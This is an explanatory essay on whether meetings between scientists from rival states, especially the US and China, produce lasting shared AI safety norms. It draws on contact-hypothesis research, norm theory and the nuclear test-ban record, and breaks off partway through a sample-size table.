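# Whether contact between scientists builds durable shared norms on AI safety across rival states

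## What contact between rival scientists is meant to do

Contact between rival scientists is direct interaction between researchers whose governments compete for power, technology or military advantage. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons, and since 2023 leading researchers from China and the West have met to discuss artificial intelligence. The people who convene and fund such meetings usually hope that researchers will not only exchange findings but also come to share norms on AI safety that outlast quarrels between their governments. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, such as not building an AI system that can copy itself without human permission.

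In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

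### Dialogues, exchanges and joint research

In a dialogue, researchers meet for a few days to discuss a problem, and often sign a statement at the end. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes one such meeting in Venice, the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on recommendations to states. He compares the series to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when about thirty scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and which he credits with influencing several arms control treaties. Gardels has ties to the project, since he edits the magazine *Noema*, whose publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the Venice meeting.

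An exchange is a longer form of contact, such as a doctoral student from Beijing spending a year in a California laboratory. It counts as an exchange even if nobody there mentions safety norms. The student shares an office, learns what the group regards as careless work, and goes home.

Joint research gives people from both sides a shared task to finish. For example, a team in Shanghai and a team in Boston might build a tool that lets one country check another's claims about how it trained a model, and each team might then try to break what the other had built. The scientists in Venice called for international collaborations of this kind to develop and stress-test verification methods. Their signed call came out of a dialogue and was not itself joint research.

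### Track II and Track 1.5

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 refers to official talks between governments. Track II is unofficial dialogue among non-officials, such as academics. Track 1.5 is also unofficial, but includes officials speaking in a personal capacity. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981.

*A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to work on conflict resolution, explains the appeal of these meetings. An official at a Track 1.5 meeting can set aside the government's talking points, test the other side's reaction to a policy idea, and keep communicating if the official talks collapse. Track II participants may talk more freely because no officials are present, and the same people can go on meeting for years. R. David Edelman had spent seven years in a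 Track II dialogue on AI and national security when he appeared on Brookings' *From Geneva*.

Neither kind of meeting binds a government. USIP's staff think both work best with some connection to the formal policy process. Practitioners use "transfer" to mean the passage of ideas and changed attitudes from participants to officials or the public. The usual example of success is the Israeli-Palestinian talks behind the Oslo Accords of 1993. The talks started as Track II and were official by the time they ended.

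The labels are used loosely. One of USIP's contributors observes that long-standing kinds of gatherings, including academic exchanges, are now often called Track II. Some writers also count a meeting as Track 1.5 if its non-official participants arrive with something close to instructions from their governments. Two delegations may therefore disagree about whether a professor at a state university is attending as a private person or a semi-official one. A funder will probably learn more by asking whom each participant will brief afterwards than by asking which track the meeting belongs to.

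### Allport's contact hypothesis

In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed what researchers now call the contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between members of two groups reduces prejudice if it takes place under favourable conditions. He did not claim that contact helps by itself, but Pettigrew (1998), in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, still found that misreading in print more than forty years later.

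Allport named four conditions. The two groups need equal status within the encounter, whatever their standing outside it, and Pettigrew adds that both must expect and perceive this equality. They need a common goal that takes active effort, as a sports team has. They need to depend on each other to reach that goal, without competing along the way. They also need the support of authorities, law or custom, which makes friendly behaviour acceptable. A conference at which one country's researchers lecture and the other's take notes does not give the groups equal status. A government that treats its scientists' foreign friendships as suspicious removes the support of authorities, even if the organisers have met the other three conditions.

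The hypothesis grew out of early field studies in the United States, some of which had opposite results. White students from the North who went to college in Alabama, where all four conditions were missing, on average became more prejudiced against Black people with each year they spent there. In the desegregated Merchant Marine, where crews depended on one another at sea and in their union, white seamen's attitudes improved the more voyages they made with Black seamen. Later researchers applied the idea to other groups, including the elderly, people with AIDS and computer programmers. Pettigrew and the psychologist Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice and that Allport's conditions strengthen the effect but are not essential to it.

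### How meeting people might change minds

Allport predicted when contact would help, but not how. Early theorists assumed that prejudice came from ignorance and that knowledge would cure it. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, describe the "Brotherhood Dinners" that American reformers held each February so that members of different groups could learn how alike they were. Much like the banquet at an international conference, these dinners took place without discussion of the groups' conflicts in society at large, which the organisers took care to avoid.

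Pettigrew and Tropp used data from 54 studies to test three explanations for the link between contact and lower prejudice. Contact might add knowledge of the other group, reduce anxiety about dealing with its members, or increase empathy, including the ability to see things from their side. They compared the three by splitting the path from contact to prejudice into two steps. For anxiety, the first step was a correlation of −0.29 between contact and anxiety (0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one), so people with more contact were less anxious. In the second step, more anxious people were also more prejudiced when the amount of contact was held constant, with a coefficient of 0.31. Multiplying the two steps gives −0.09, about 31 per cent of the whole association between contact and prejudice in those samples.

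The same calculation gives about 30 per cent for empathy and only 6 per cent for knowledge. These shares cannot be added because the three factors are correlated. The evidence includes surveys as well as experiments, so the figures are stronger evidence of a pattern than of a cause. Still, the gap between knowledge and the other two is wide. Pettigrew's earlier review contains a likely reason for it. Psychologists who study stereotypes had concluded that contrary evidence shifts a stereotype only if people contradict it starkly, often and in many settings, and seem typical of their group; few meetings meet all these conditions.

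Pettigrew also proposed that behaviour can change before attitudes do. People who cooperate because the situation requires it may later revise their opinions to match their behaviour. This could matter a good deal for safety norms, because two laboratories that run the same danger tests on their models for a joint project are already practising a standard, even if they don't yet believe in it.

### The chain of claims

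Scientists from rival states can become less anxious about each other without their states keeping a shared safety norm. In *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of evidence for USIP, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) report that practitioners expect dialogues to change the participants first, and then their communities and societies through them. They also warn that some of the evidence for this is dubious or missing. In an earlier survey of more than 100 USIP-funded dialogue projects, over half aimed to build relationships, and a little under a third aimed to produce proposals that officials could use.

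For AI scientists, the hope comes down to five claims:

1. Meeting changes researchers' attitudes to the people they meet.
2. Those attitudes spread to the other side as a whole.
3. Researchers on both sides come to share a standard of conduct.
4. Their governments adopt the standard.
5. The standard lasts, through political quarrels and after the meetings have stopped.

Any of these claims can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. A researcher may regard one Chinese co-author as a trusted friend and still think Chinese laboratories in general are reckless. Two delegations may like each other very much and still disagree about which models are dangerous. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of holding, a figure invented for illustration, given that the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about one time in six. A funder who is fairly confident about every step should therefore be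 much less confident about the whole.

A shared standard can also emerge without this chain. Scientists who never became friendly may settle on the same rule because they have read the same experiments. Governments may also adopt one for their own reasons, and the November 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi shows how hard it can be to tell whether they did. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination so that AI always remains under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Neither report describes any role for scientists. A dialogue that had recommended human control for years might have influenced the result, but similar wording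 would be weak evidence that it did.

### What researchers have measured

Psychologists have studied people's attitudes to those they meet, and the spread of those attitudes, which they call generalisation, far more than any later effects of contact. Pettigrew separates three kinds of generalisation: from one situation to another, from individuals to their whole group, and from that group to others that had no part in the contact. Hopes for contact between rival scientists depend mostly on the second kind, but the first also matters, because goodwill from a conference abroad has to last after the scientists return to work.

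Researchers often report such changes as effect sizes. An effect size is the change in an outcome divided by how much that outcome normally varies between people. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, gives the formula, which for a study of contact would read:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean with contact} - \text{mean without contact}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. Suppose that researchers who attended a dialogue rate their trust in the other side's scientists at 5.4 out of 10 on average, that similar researchers who did not attend rate it at 5.0, and that the standard deviation is 2. The effect size is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2.

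Coe, following the statistician Jacob Cohen, compares an effect of 0.2 to the difference in height between 15-year-old and 16-year-old girls in the United States, which is real but hard to notice. Girls of 14 and 18 differ by about 0.5, and girls of 13 and 18 by about 0.8. At 0.2, the average person in the contact group scores higher than 58 per cent of the people without contact, compared with 50 per cent if contact had no effect. The measure lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. Whether a change of 0.2 was worth the money depends on what the contact cost and what else the same money could have done.

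Research on intergroup contact mostly measures changes in prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp included a study in their 2008 review only if prejudice was the outcome and the researchers had measured it in individuals. That rule is sensible for psychologists, but it excludes studies of whether a profession adopted a standard or a state changed its policy. Psychologists mostly treat norms as something that helps or hinders contact, whereas the conveners of AI dialogues hope contact will produce them. In the American housing studies that Pettigrew reviews, for example, white tenants in desegregated projects expected their neighbours to approve of friendliness across racial lines, while those in segregated projects feared that other whites would shun them for it.

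Prejudice may be the wrong thing to measure among scientists. A Chinese and an American researcher can have no dislike for each other's people and still each suspect that the other's laboratory will cut corners to get ahead, or that the other's government will make it do so. A questionnaire on prejudice would miss that suspicion. Evidence on shared standards, what governments do with them and how long they last has to come from what scientists signed, how their laboratories then behaved and what their states adopted.

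## Deciding what would count as a durable shared norm

Warm relations, a signed text or a later government announcement can all exist without a norm, though a funder who asks whether a dialogue worked will probably hear about one of these. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor. For example, "Responsible laboratories test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it" would be a norm if laboratories that think of themselves as responsible believed it and expected it of each other. Norms differ from other rules in that members of the group approve of those who keep the standard and disapprove of those who break it, a quality Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness".

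A norm concerns conduct, so goodwill, which is a feeling about people, does not count as one. A joint statement shows that particular people were willing to sign a particular text at the time. A treaty is a legal instrument that may record a norm states already follow, or may have little effect on what they do.

Shared interests are hard to tell from a shared norm because both can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company both choose not to publish their best models because each wants to sell access to them. Their shared practice is not a norm, because neither would blame the other for publishing a model, and each would publish its own as soon as that became more profitable.

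Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how people justify their actions. When the United States kept using land mines in South Korea, it explained at length why it had to. They argue that it would have had nothing to explain if a norm against mines had not been emerging. They also measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to produce. Otherwise the reasoning would be circular, because states' restraint would be used both as proof of the norm and as the behaviour the norm explains.

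### How norms emerge, spread and become taken for granted

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage "life cycle" of norms. In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade states to accept a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted a treaty protecting medical staff and wounded soldiers. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they compete with older ideas about what is proper. Dunant's colleagues, for example, had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

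Once enough states accept the standard to reach a tipping point, the second stage begins, a "cascade" in which other states follow quickly. They may follow to look legitimate, to fit in, or because their leaders want others to think well of them. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and then about 48 more adopted it in twenty years. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Professional training and habit can both help bring this about. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in passing that Track II diplomacy may work through habit, with repeated joint work leading to trust and eventually to shared norms.

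They estimate that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, but admit that nobody has explained why it happens or can predict when. Many norms never get that far. Other scholars describe the process differently. E-IR's *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* mentions a "spiral" model in which domestic support and opposition drive the change.

Finnemore and Sikkink also describe critical states, without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. For two rivals, this idea is more useful than counting states. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. A norm on the most advanced AI systems could hardly work without both the United States and China, however many other governments endorsed it.

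### Five tests

A durable shared norm should pass five tests: both sides state it, both practise it, both states adopt it, outsiders can check it, and it survives a political break or the end of the contact. One candidate is the earlier example, that no laboratory should build an AI system that can copy itself without human permission.

The standard counts as stated if researchers on each side present it to their own colleagues, in their own language, and it is specific enough that someone could violate it. It does not count if the only text is an English communiqué in favour of "responsible development", or if the two language versions differ on what counts as permission. Outsiders can compare the versions and read what signatories write for domestic audiences. A Chinese signatory repeating the standard in a domestic journal is better evidence than a second joint statement.

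Practice means keeping to the standard even when that requires a sacrifice. A laboratory does not show restraint by not building a self-copying system if it lacked the ability to build one. The best evidence would be a project that a laboratory stopped or redesigned because of the standard. Published test results and former employees' accounts would also help. A written company policy is weaker evidence, since the company might not follow it.

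A norm counts as adopted by both states only if each has taken an official act, such as passing a law, issuing a regulation, declaring a moratorium or ratifying a treaty. A leader's speech does not count if no ministry acts on it. Official acts are usually the easiest evidence to collect because governments publish laws and record votes, although they may keep military instructions secret.

Outsiders can check a norm if someone other than the two governments could detect a violation large enough to matter. Judging this requires technical evidence about what the inspectors or instruments can detect, what they would miss, and who may see the data. A norm that covers only published models might meet this test, but one that covers secret military systems might not, even if both sides fully complied.

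Survival takes the longest to judge, because the standard has to hold after a serious quarrel between the governments, or after the meetings have stopped and the original participants have changed jobs. An outsider should compare what each side did before either event with what it does a year or more afterwards. If neither has happened, the right grade is "not yet tested", though a funder hoping for success may be tempted to record a pass.

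The five grades should stay separate because an average would hide the difference between a norm that both sides state but neither practises and one that both practise but nobody can verify.

### The restraint on nuclear test explosions

The norm against nuclear test explosions is a useful case to grade because its record of compliance is much stronger than its legal standing. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists the nine that have not done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

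Even so, the norm against nuclear testing passes the test of statement, though less clearly than it once did. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have had voluntary moratoria on testing since the 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), all five understand the test ban treaty to cover any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. But in October 2025 President Trump told the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, and that year the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the treaty in a UN committee.

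The quarrel that followed contains the kind of justification that Finnemore and Sikkink treat as a sign of a norm. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that an American official alleged China had hidden its tests because it knew they broke its commitments. China called the charge groundless and urged the United States to renew its own moratorium. It did not claim a right to test. The exchange shows that both governments expect others to disapprove of testing, but it does not show that either feels bound to refrain from it.

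Judged by what states do, the norm against nuclear testing passes for explosions large enough to detect, but compliance is unknown for very small ones. The physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) report in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since 1998. The United States disputes this, alleging that Russia has carried out very small tests and that China set off an explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its former test site. Von Hippel and his co-authors reply that the United States has published no evidence about Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence about China.

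States have only partly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By February 2026, 178 had ratified it, far more than the third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm's tipping point. They also suggest treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough marker that a norm exists. This treaty has not entered into force, because 44 specified states must all ratify it first, so by that marker there is no norm against testing. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory. For the three largest nuclear powers, restraint on testing therefore rests mostly on national policy, which a later leader can reverse.

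Outside monitoring works well for explosions above a certain size. The CTBTO, which is preparing for the treaty's entry into force, runs a worldwide network of sensors that detected all six North Korean tests. The network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a threshold roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). On the day of the alleged Chinese test, it recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) put both events far below that threshold and could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

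Explosions below the threshold can still be useful. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that tests of between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a state improve its weapon designs. A state might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which in rock could reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 1,000-ton test might then look like one of 25 to 50 tons, although the state could not be sure of the reduction in advance. Near known test sites, seismologists can sometimes detect much smaller explosions by comparing signals with those of past tests.

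On-site inspection could settle some of these disputes, but the treaty allows it only after entry into force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Kommersant's interview with the head of the organisation. A month earlier, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) had reported talks between the two countries on this more direct form of checking.

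The norm has also survived several political breaks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, as Daily Sabah reports. In October 2026, a year after Trump's instruction, the Arms Control Association wrote that still no state was openly violating the test ban. The norm therefore passes, but only conditionally, because Russia has warned that it is ready to test if the United States does. Such public threats to abandon the norm show that governments do not take it for granted, in the life cycle's terms.

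### Whether contact produced the norm

A norm can pass all five tests even if meetings between scientists did nothing to produce it. Self-interest, domestic politics or fear might have produced it instead, and all three are plausible in the case of nuclear testing. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, its rivals would too, and could then catch up in nuclear knowledge. That lead gives the United States a selfish reason to support a ban. American voters were also pressing for restraint, and about a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to call for a freeze in the arms race. Both superpowers also had reason to be afraid, because tension between them was at its highest since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

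Dates can rule out some explanations. In May 1986, Soviet and American scientists agreed to set up joint seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. That agreement cannot have caused the Soviet moratorium on testing, which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had begun in August 1985. Earlier contact might have caused it, because the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who became a close adviser to Gorbachev, had already discussed arms control with senior American physicists.

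On the American side the order of events fits better. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and von Hippel and his co-authors write that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. They took part in these events and might see their own work as important. The Senate took another six years to agree, and the Soviet Union no longer existed when a moratorium became law in October 1992. The timing is also a problem for the interest explanation, because the United States had presumably learned more than anyone from its tests by 1985, yet President Reagan declined to join Gorbachev's moratorium. On this evidence, contact probably helped make a test ban credible in Congress, but it is much harder to argue that there would have been no ban without contact.

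Interest and contact can also overlap as explanations. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, argues that specialists help states identify their interests. If American physicists had convinced Soviet advisers that a test ban would make the Soviet Union safer, a historian might correctly write that Moscow acted out of self-interest but miss the physicists' influence.

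### Evidence that helps to settle the cause

Conveners of AI dialogues can collect better evidence than historians of the test ban have, if they start early. They first need a record of what each participant thought and what each laboratory did before the first meeting. People who accept an invitation to a safety dialogue may well care about safety already, and without that record, their agreement afterwards can look like a result of the meeting.

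A comparison group deals with changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose that 60 per cent of participants supported a standard before a dialogue and 70 per cent a year later. Among similar researchers who did not attend, support rose from 40 to 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but the calculation is a common one:

$$\text{estimated effect of contact} = (70 - 60) - (50 - 40) = 0 \text{ percentage points}$$

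Both groups moved by ten points, perhaps because everyone had read about the same accident. Subtracting one group's change from the other's assumes that both would have changed equally without the dialogue. Choosing participants by lot from qualified applicants makes that assumption much safer than comparing people who came with people who declined.

No such lottery is possible for governments, and with only two of them there is little to compare. A partial substitute is to compare standards. If a dialogue discussed self-copying systems but not AI in cyberattacks, and both governments later adopted rules on both, the dialogue looks less important than if they had acted only on self-copying. Finnemore and Sikkink point to process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see who persuaded whom. This works best if the convener writes down in advance what each explanation predicts.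 For example, if contact caused a change in position, it should have come after officials heard from participants, whereas if fear caused it, it should have come after an accident, whether or not officials had heard from any participants.

Internal documents can show whether contact between scientists influenced a government's rule. A ministry draft that copies an unusual definition from a dialogue paper is good evidence of influence, and a memo from before the first meeting that recommends the same rule for commercial reasons is good evidence against it. Governments may keep such papers closed for decades, so failing to find them proves little. In the meantime, participants can keep a dated log of which officials they briefed and what they said. This is better evidence than an interview years later, when knowing the outcome can distort people's memories.

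The last piece of evidence is whether the laboratories still follow the standard a year or two after the contact stops. Someone should put this question to staff who never attended a meeting, since the original participants may keep to the standard only out of loyalty to each other. It has become a norm if newcomers follow it and would think badly of a colleague who didn't. Funders have to pay for this follow-up in the original grant, since the convener may have no money left after the meetings end.

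## Estimating how much contact changes attitudes

Estimates of how much contact reduces prejudice have fallen from about 0.4 standard deviations in 2006 to about 0.1 in 2025. These estimates come from meta-analyses, which pool many studies into one average. Most of the fall came from stricter rules about which results to count. With an effect of 0.4, the average person who had contact would think better of the other group than 66 per cent of people who had none. With an effect of 0.1, that figure would be 54 per cent.

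### From surveys to experiments

The high estimate comes from Pettigrew and Tropp's *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, which combined 515 studies of 250,089 people in 38 countries. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, gives the average effect as 0.43, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice.

Only about 5 per cent of those studies were experiments, in which researchers randomly assign who has contact with whom. Most of the others compared people who already had different amounts of contact. Such comparisons can mislead because tolerant people seek out members of other groups and prejudiced people avoid them. To address this selection, Pettigrew and Tropp cited studies that had estimated the influence in both directions. Prejudiced people did avoid contact, but contact generally affected prejudice more than prejudice affected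 contact. Pettigrew and Tropp also rated how much choice the participants in each sample had had about contact, and concluded that selection did not explain their result.

Random assignment removes the problem of selection. In one South African experiment, white students whose university randomly assigned them Black roommates became less prejudiced on a test of unconscious associations. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green pooled 27 experiments that had measured outcomes after a delay. Lowe reports that the average effect was 0.39, almost the same as in 2006, which suggests that selection had not inflated the earlier figure by much. The average could still be too high for other reasons.

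### Publication bias and outcome switching

Publication bias is the tendency for statistically significant results to be published more often than others. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose contact has a true effect of 0.1 and many teams test it, each with 20 people who have contact and 20 who don't. Their estimates will scatter widely around 0.1, and only those above about 0.62 will be significant in the expected direction. If journals published only those, readers would conclude that the effect was at least six times its true size. Estimates from large studies scatter much less, so selective publication distorts them less. A common sign of publication bias is therefore that small studies report bigger effects than large ones.

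Paluck and her colleagues found this pattern in their 27 experiments. They fitted a line relating each study's effect to its precision, then extended it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. Lowe (2024) points out in an earlier draft of *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* that the predicted effect for such a study was roughly zero. The margin of error on that prediction ran from −0.46 to 0.43, so it could not rule out the original average. The average effect was 0.016 in the three experiments whose researchers had filed a detailed analysis plan in advance, which is more telling evidence, although it comes from few studies.

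Outcome switching can exaggerate an effect within a single study. A team that measures ten unrelated attitudes has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant change even if contact does nothing. If the team then writes its paper around that change, contact will appear to have worked. In a related practice, p-hacking, researchers try several analyses and keep one that makes the result significant. Lowe stresses that this kind of bias can arise without misconduct. Pre-registration guards against it because researchers publicly name their main outcomes before analysing the results and cannot easily swap them afterwards.

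Gwen-Jirō Clochard, an economist at Osaka University, extended the collection to 44 papers in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.22, but only about 0.13 in the 13 pre-registered studies. In *Reducing Prejudice* (2026), Clochard pooled 61 papers on face-to-face contact and found a higher average of 0.29. The same warning signs remained, with larger studies reporting smaller effects and results bunching just past the threshold for significance.

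Clochard tried two corrections. The first extrapolates to a perfectly precise study, much as Paluck and her colleagues did, and gives an estimate of 0.24. The second assumes that researchers had no motive to manipulate results that were not favourable to contact, and uses those results to reconstruct the full set. It gives 0.17. Pre-registered studies alone average 0.15, about half the overall figure.

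### Counting only what researchers registered

Lowe, who has run contact experiments in India, tried to avoid the bias instead of correcting for it. Starting from 2,483 entries in three public registries, Lowe found 53 experiments that qualified and located results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. From each experiment, Lowe took only the effects on outcomes that the researchers had registered as primary, regardless of what their paper emphasised. For 13 studies that Clochard had also covered in 2024, this lowered the average effect from 0.12 in Clochard's coding to 0.04.

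Some experiments with disappointing results could still have gone unreported. For the 2024 draft, Lowe asked the researchers behind 12 missing experiments what had happened. Five had stopped for practical reasons, such as trouble with recruitment or an ongoing conflict, and three had not yet collected their final data. These answers make it unlikely that many disappointing results are missing.

Lowe's average effect for contact alone is 0.08, which for a yes-or-no outcome is like raising the share of people who say yes from 50 to 54 per cent. The average comes from experiments that change little besides who people meet, for example by putting some players in mixed sports teams and others in teams from a single group. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had a slightly larger average effect of 0.13 compared with people who had no programme.

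In the 2024 draft, the estimated effect of contact alone was 0.03 to 0.05, based on 34 experiments. The final version added a third registry, which contributed four more experiments on online contact, mostly text chats between Americans of opposing parties. Online experiments had effects about 0.25 larger than face-to-face ones, so they probably explain some of the increase. Lowe suggests that people may be less anxious online, or that researchers may run online studies more carefully. Participants may also be giving the answers they think the researchers want, which could also bias a convener's survey of guests whose flights the convener paid for.

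Effects also vary from place to place, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Allowing for this variation, Lowe predicts with 95 per cent probability that a new programme of contact alone would have an effect between −0.2 and 0.35. About a quarter of new programmes should have effects below zero, because zero is 0.8 standard deviations below the average of 0.08 and roughly 21 per cent of a normal distribution lies below that point. Uncertainty about the average adds a little more. Many of these negative effects would be too small to notice, so the forecast implies real damage in fewer than one dialogue in four. Only 8 of the 209 outcomes in Clochard's collection were significantly negative, although small studies would miss moderate harm as well as moderate benefit.

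An experiment in Lebanon shows that a questionnaire on prejudice alone can miss harm caused by contact. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) placed Lebanese and Syrian adolescents in either mixed or separate classes for a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese, the dominant group, accounted for this difference in attendance, and the researchers found signs that some of them had felt their status was threatened or had bad experiences.

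### The case for a larger effect

Pettigrew and Tropp expected the charge of publication bias, so they compared the published studies with 88 unpublished ones, mostly graduate dissertations, and ran several statistical tests for missing results. They concluded in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* that publication bias did not explain their finding, and that the more rigorous studies had larger effects.

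Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 claim that more rigorous studies found larger effects is hard to reconcile with later experiments, in which stricter methods went with smaller effects. A likely reason is that a study could count as rigorous in 2006 without a pre-analysis plan. None of the experiments they collected had one, so researchers could assign people at random, measure their attitudes carefully and still choose afterwards which outcomes to report.

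A stronger defence is that experiments may understate the effect because participants go home and talk. If they pass their new attitudes on to people in the comparison group, both groups improve and the difference between them shrinks. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole communities, instead of individuals, to each group. Lowe describes a trial in Nigeria, where farmers and herders were in conflict. Ten communities had an 18-month programme in which mixed committees spent $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, and five had no programme. Attitudes improved in those ten even though most residents had not taken part. Fifteen communities are too few to settle the matter, but attitudes could well spread the same way among AI safety researchers, who belong to a small field and read each other's work.

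Most of the experiments tested very little contact. The median in Lowe's collection was one hour, and in half of the programmes each participant met only one person from the other group. Defenders can also point to this, but their argument is weaker because longer contact did not work better. In Hungary, researchers rearranged school seating plans so that pupils spent hundreds of hours beside someone of another ethnic group or the other sex. Two studies, each with more than 2,000 pupils, found no clear effect on the main outcomes.

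The dispute is more about the size of the effect than its direction. All of Clochard's corrected averages are above zero. Lowe recommends adding contact to programmes where it costs little, and doubts that other ways of reducing prejudice would do better under equally strict rules. For someone planning a dialogue, 0.1 is a much safer assumption than 0.4. Although the two reviewers used different rules for including studies, their averages for pre-registered experiments were 0.08 and 0.15.

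### How long the change lasts

Two meta-analyses suggest that changed attitudes persist. *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab* (Lemmer and Wagner, 2015) found that programmes in real-world settings improved attitudes both shortly after they ended (123 comparisons, 11,371 participants) and at least a month later (25 comparisons, 1,650 participants). Clochard also found that the effect did not fade with time, but of the 209 outcomes in that meta-analysis, 117 were measured on or before the last day of contact and only 44 more than a month afterwards.

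Clochard warns, however, that researchers may measure a second time only if the first result looked good. In that case the later averages come mainly from the successful programmes, while the early averages come from all of them. Even if every effect had shrunk by half, the two averages might look alike.

Comparing early and late measurements from the same experiment is safer, and Lowe did this where the data allowed. For contact alone, effects measured on the same day were about 0.08 larger than later ones, and each month of delay reduced the effect by a further 0.02. Programmes that combined contact with other activities showed no such monthly decline. If the decline for contact alone were linear, an effect of 0.08 would disappear in four months, but this is only a rough guide because few experiments have measurements at several dates.

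The best-known case of fading comes from the Norwegian army, where researchers assigned recruits at random to shared rooms for an eight-week boot camp, which gave them more than 1,000 hours of contact. Men who lived with women had more egalitarian attitudes at the end, but six months later the researchers found no effect. The study measured men's attitudes to women, so it is only indirect evidence about rival states. The study also lowers Lowe's average a little, because the researchers had pre-registered only the later measurement.

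Friendships seem to last longer than general attitudes. In Iraq, Christian footballers who had played in mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than others to be training with Muslims six months later. Hindu and Muslim boys who went to a two-week camp in West Bengal still had more friends from the other religion after a year. Neither result shows that goodwill extended to the other group as a whole. But they suggest asking participants in a scientific dialogue whom they have written to or worked with about six months after it ends, since a questionnaire on the last afternoon will probably record their attitudes when they are most favourable.

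### How many people a study needs

Most dialogues are far too small for anyone to measure an effect of the size that these experiments lead one to expect. Suppose a convener compares two groups of $n$ people, only one of which attends, and wants to detect a true effect of $d$ standard deviations. Chance differences between individuals give the comparison a standard error, or typical error, of $\sqrt{2/n}$. A result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of such a result, the usual target, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in all. Setting $d$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives:

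$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Because the formula squares the effect, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

| True effect | Origin of the figure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* | 85 |
| 0.29 | Clochard, all studies | 190 |
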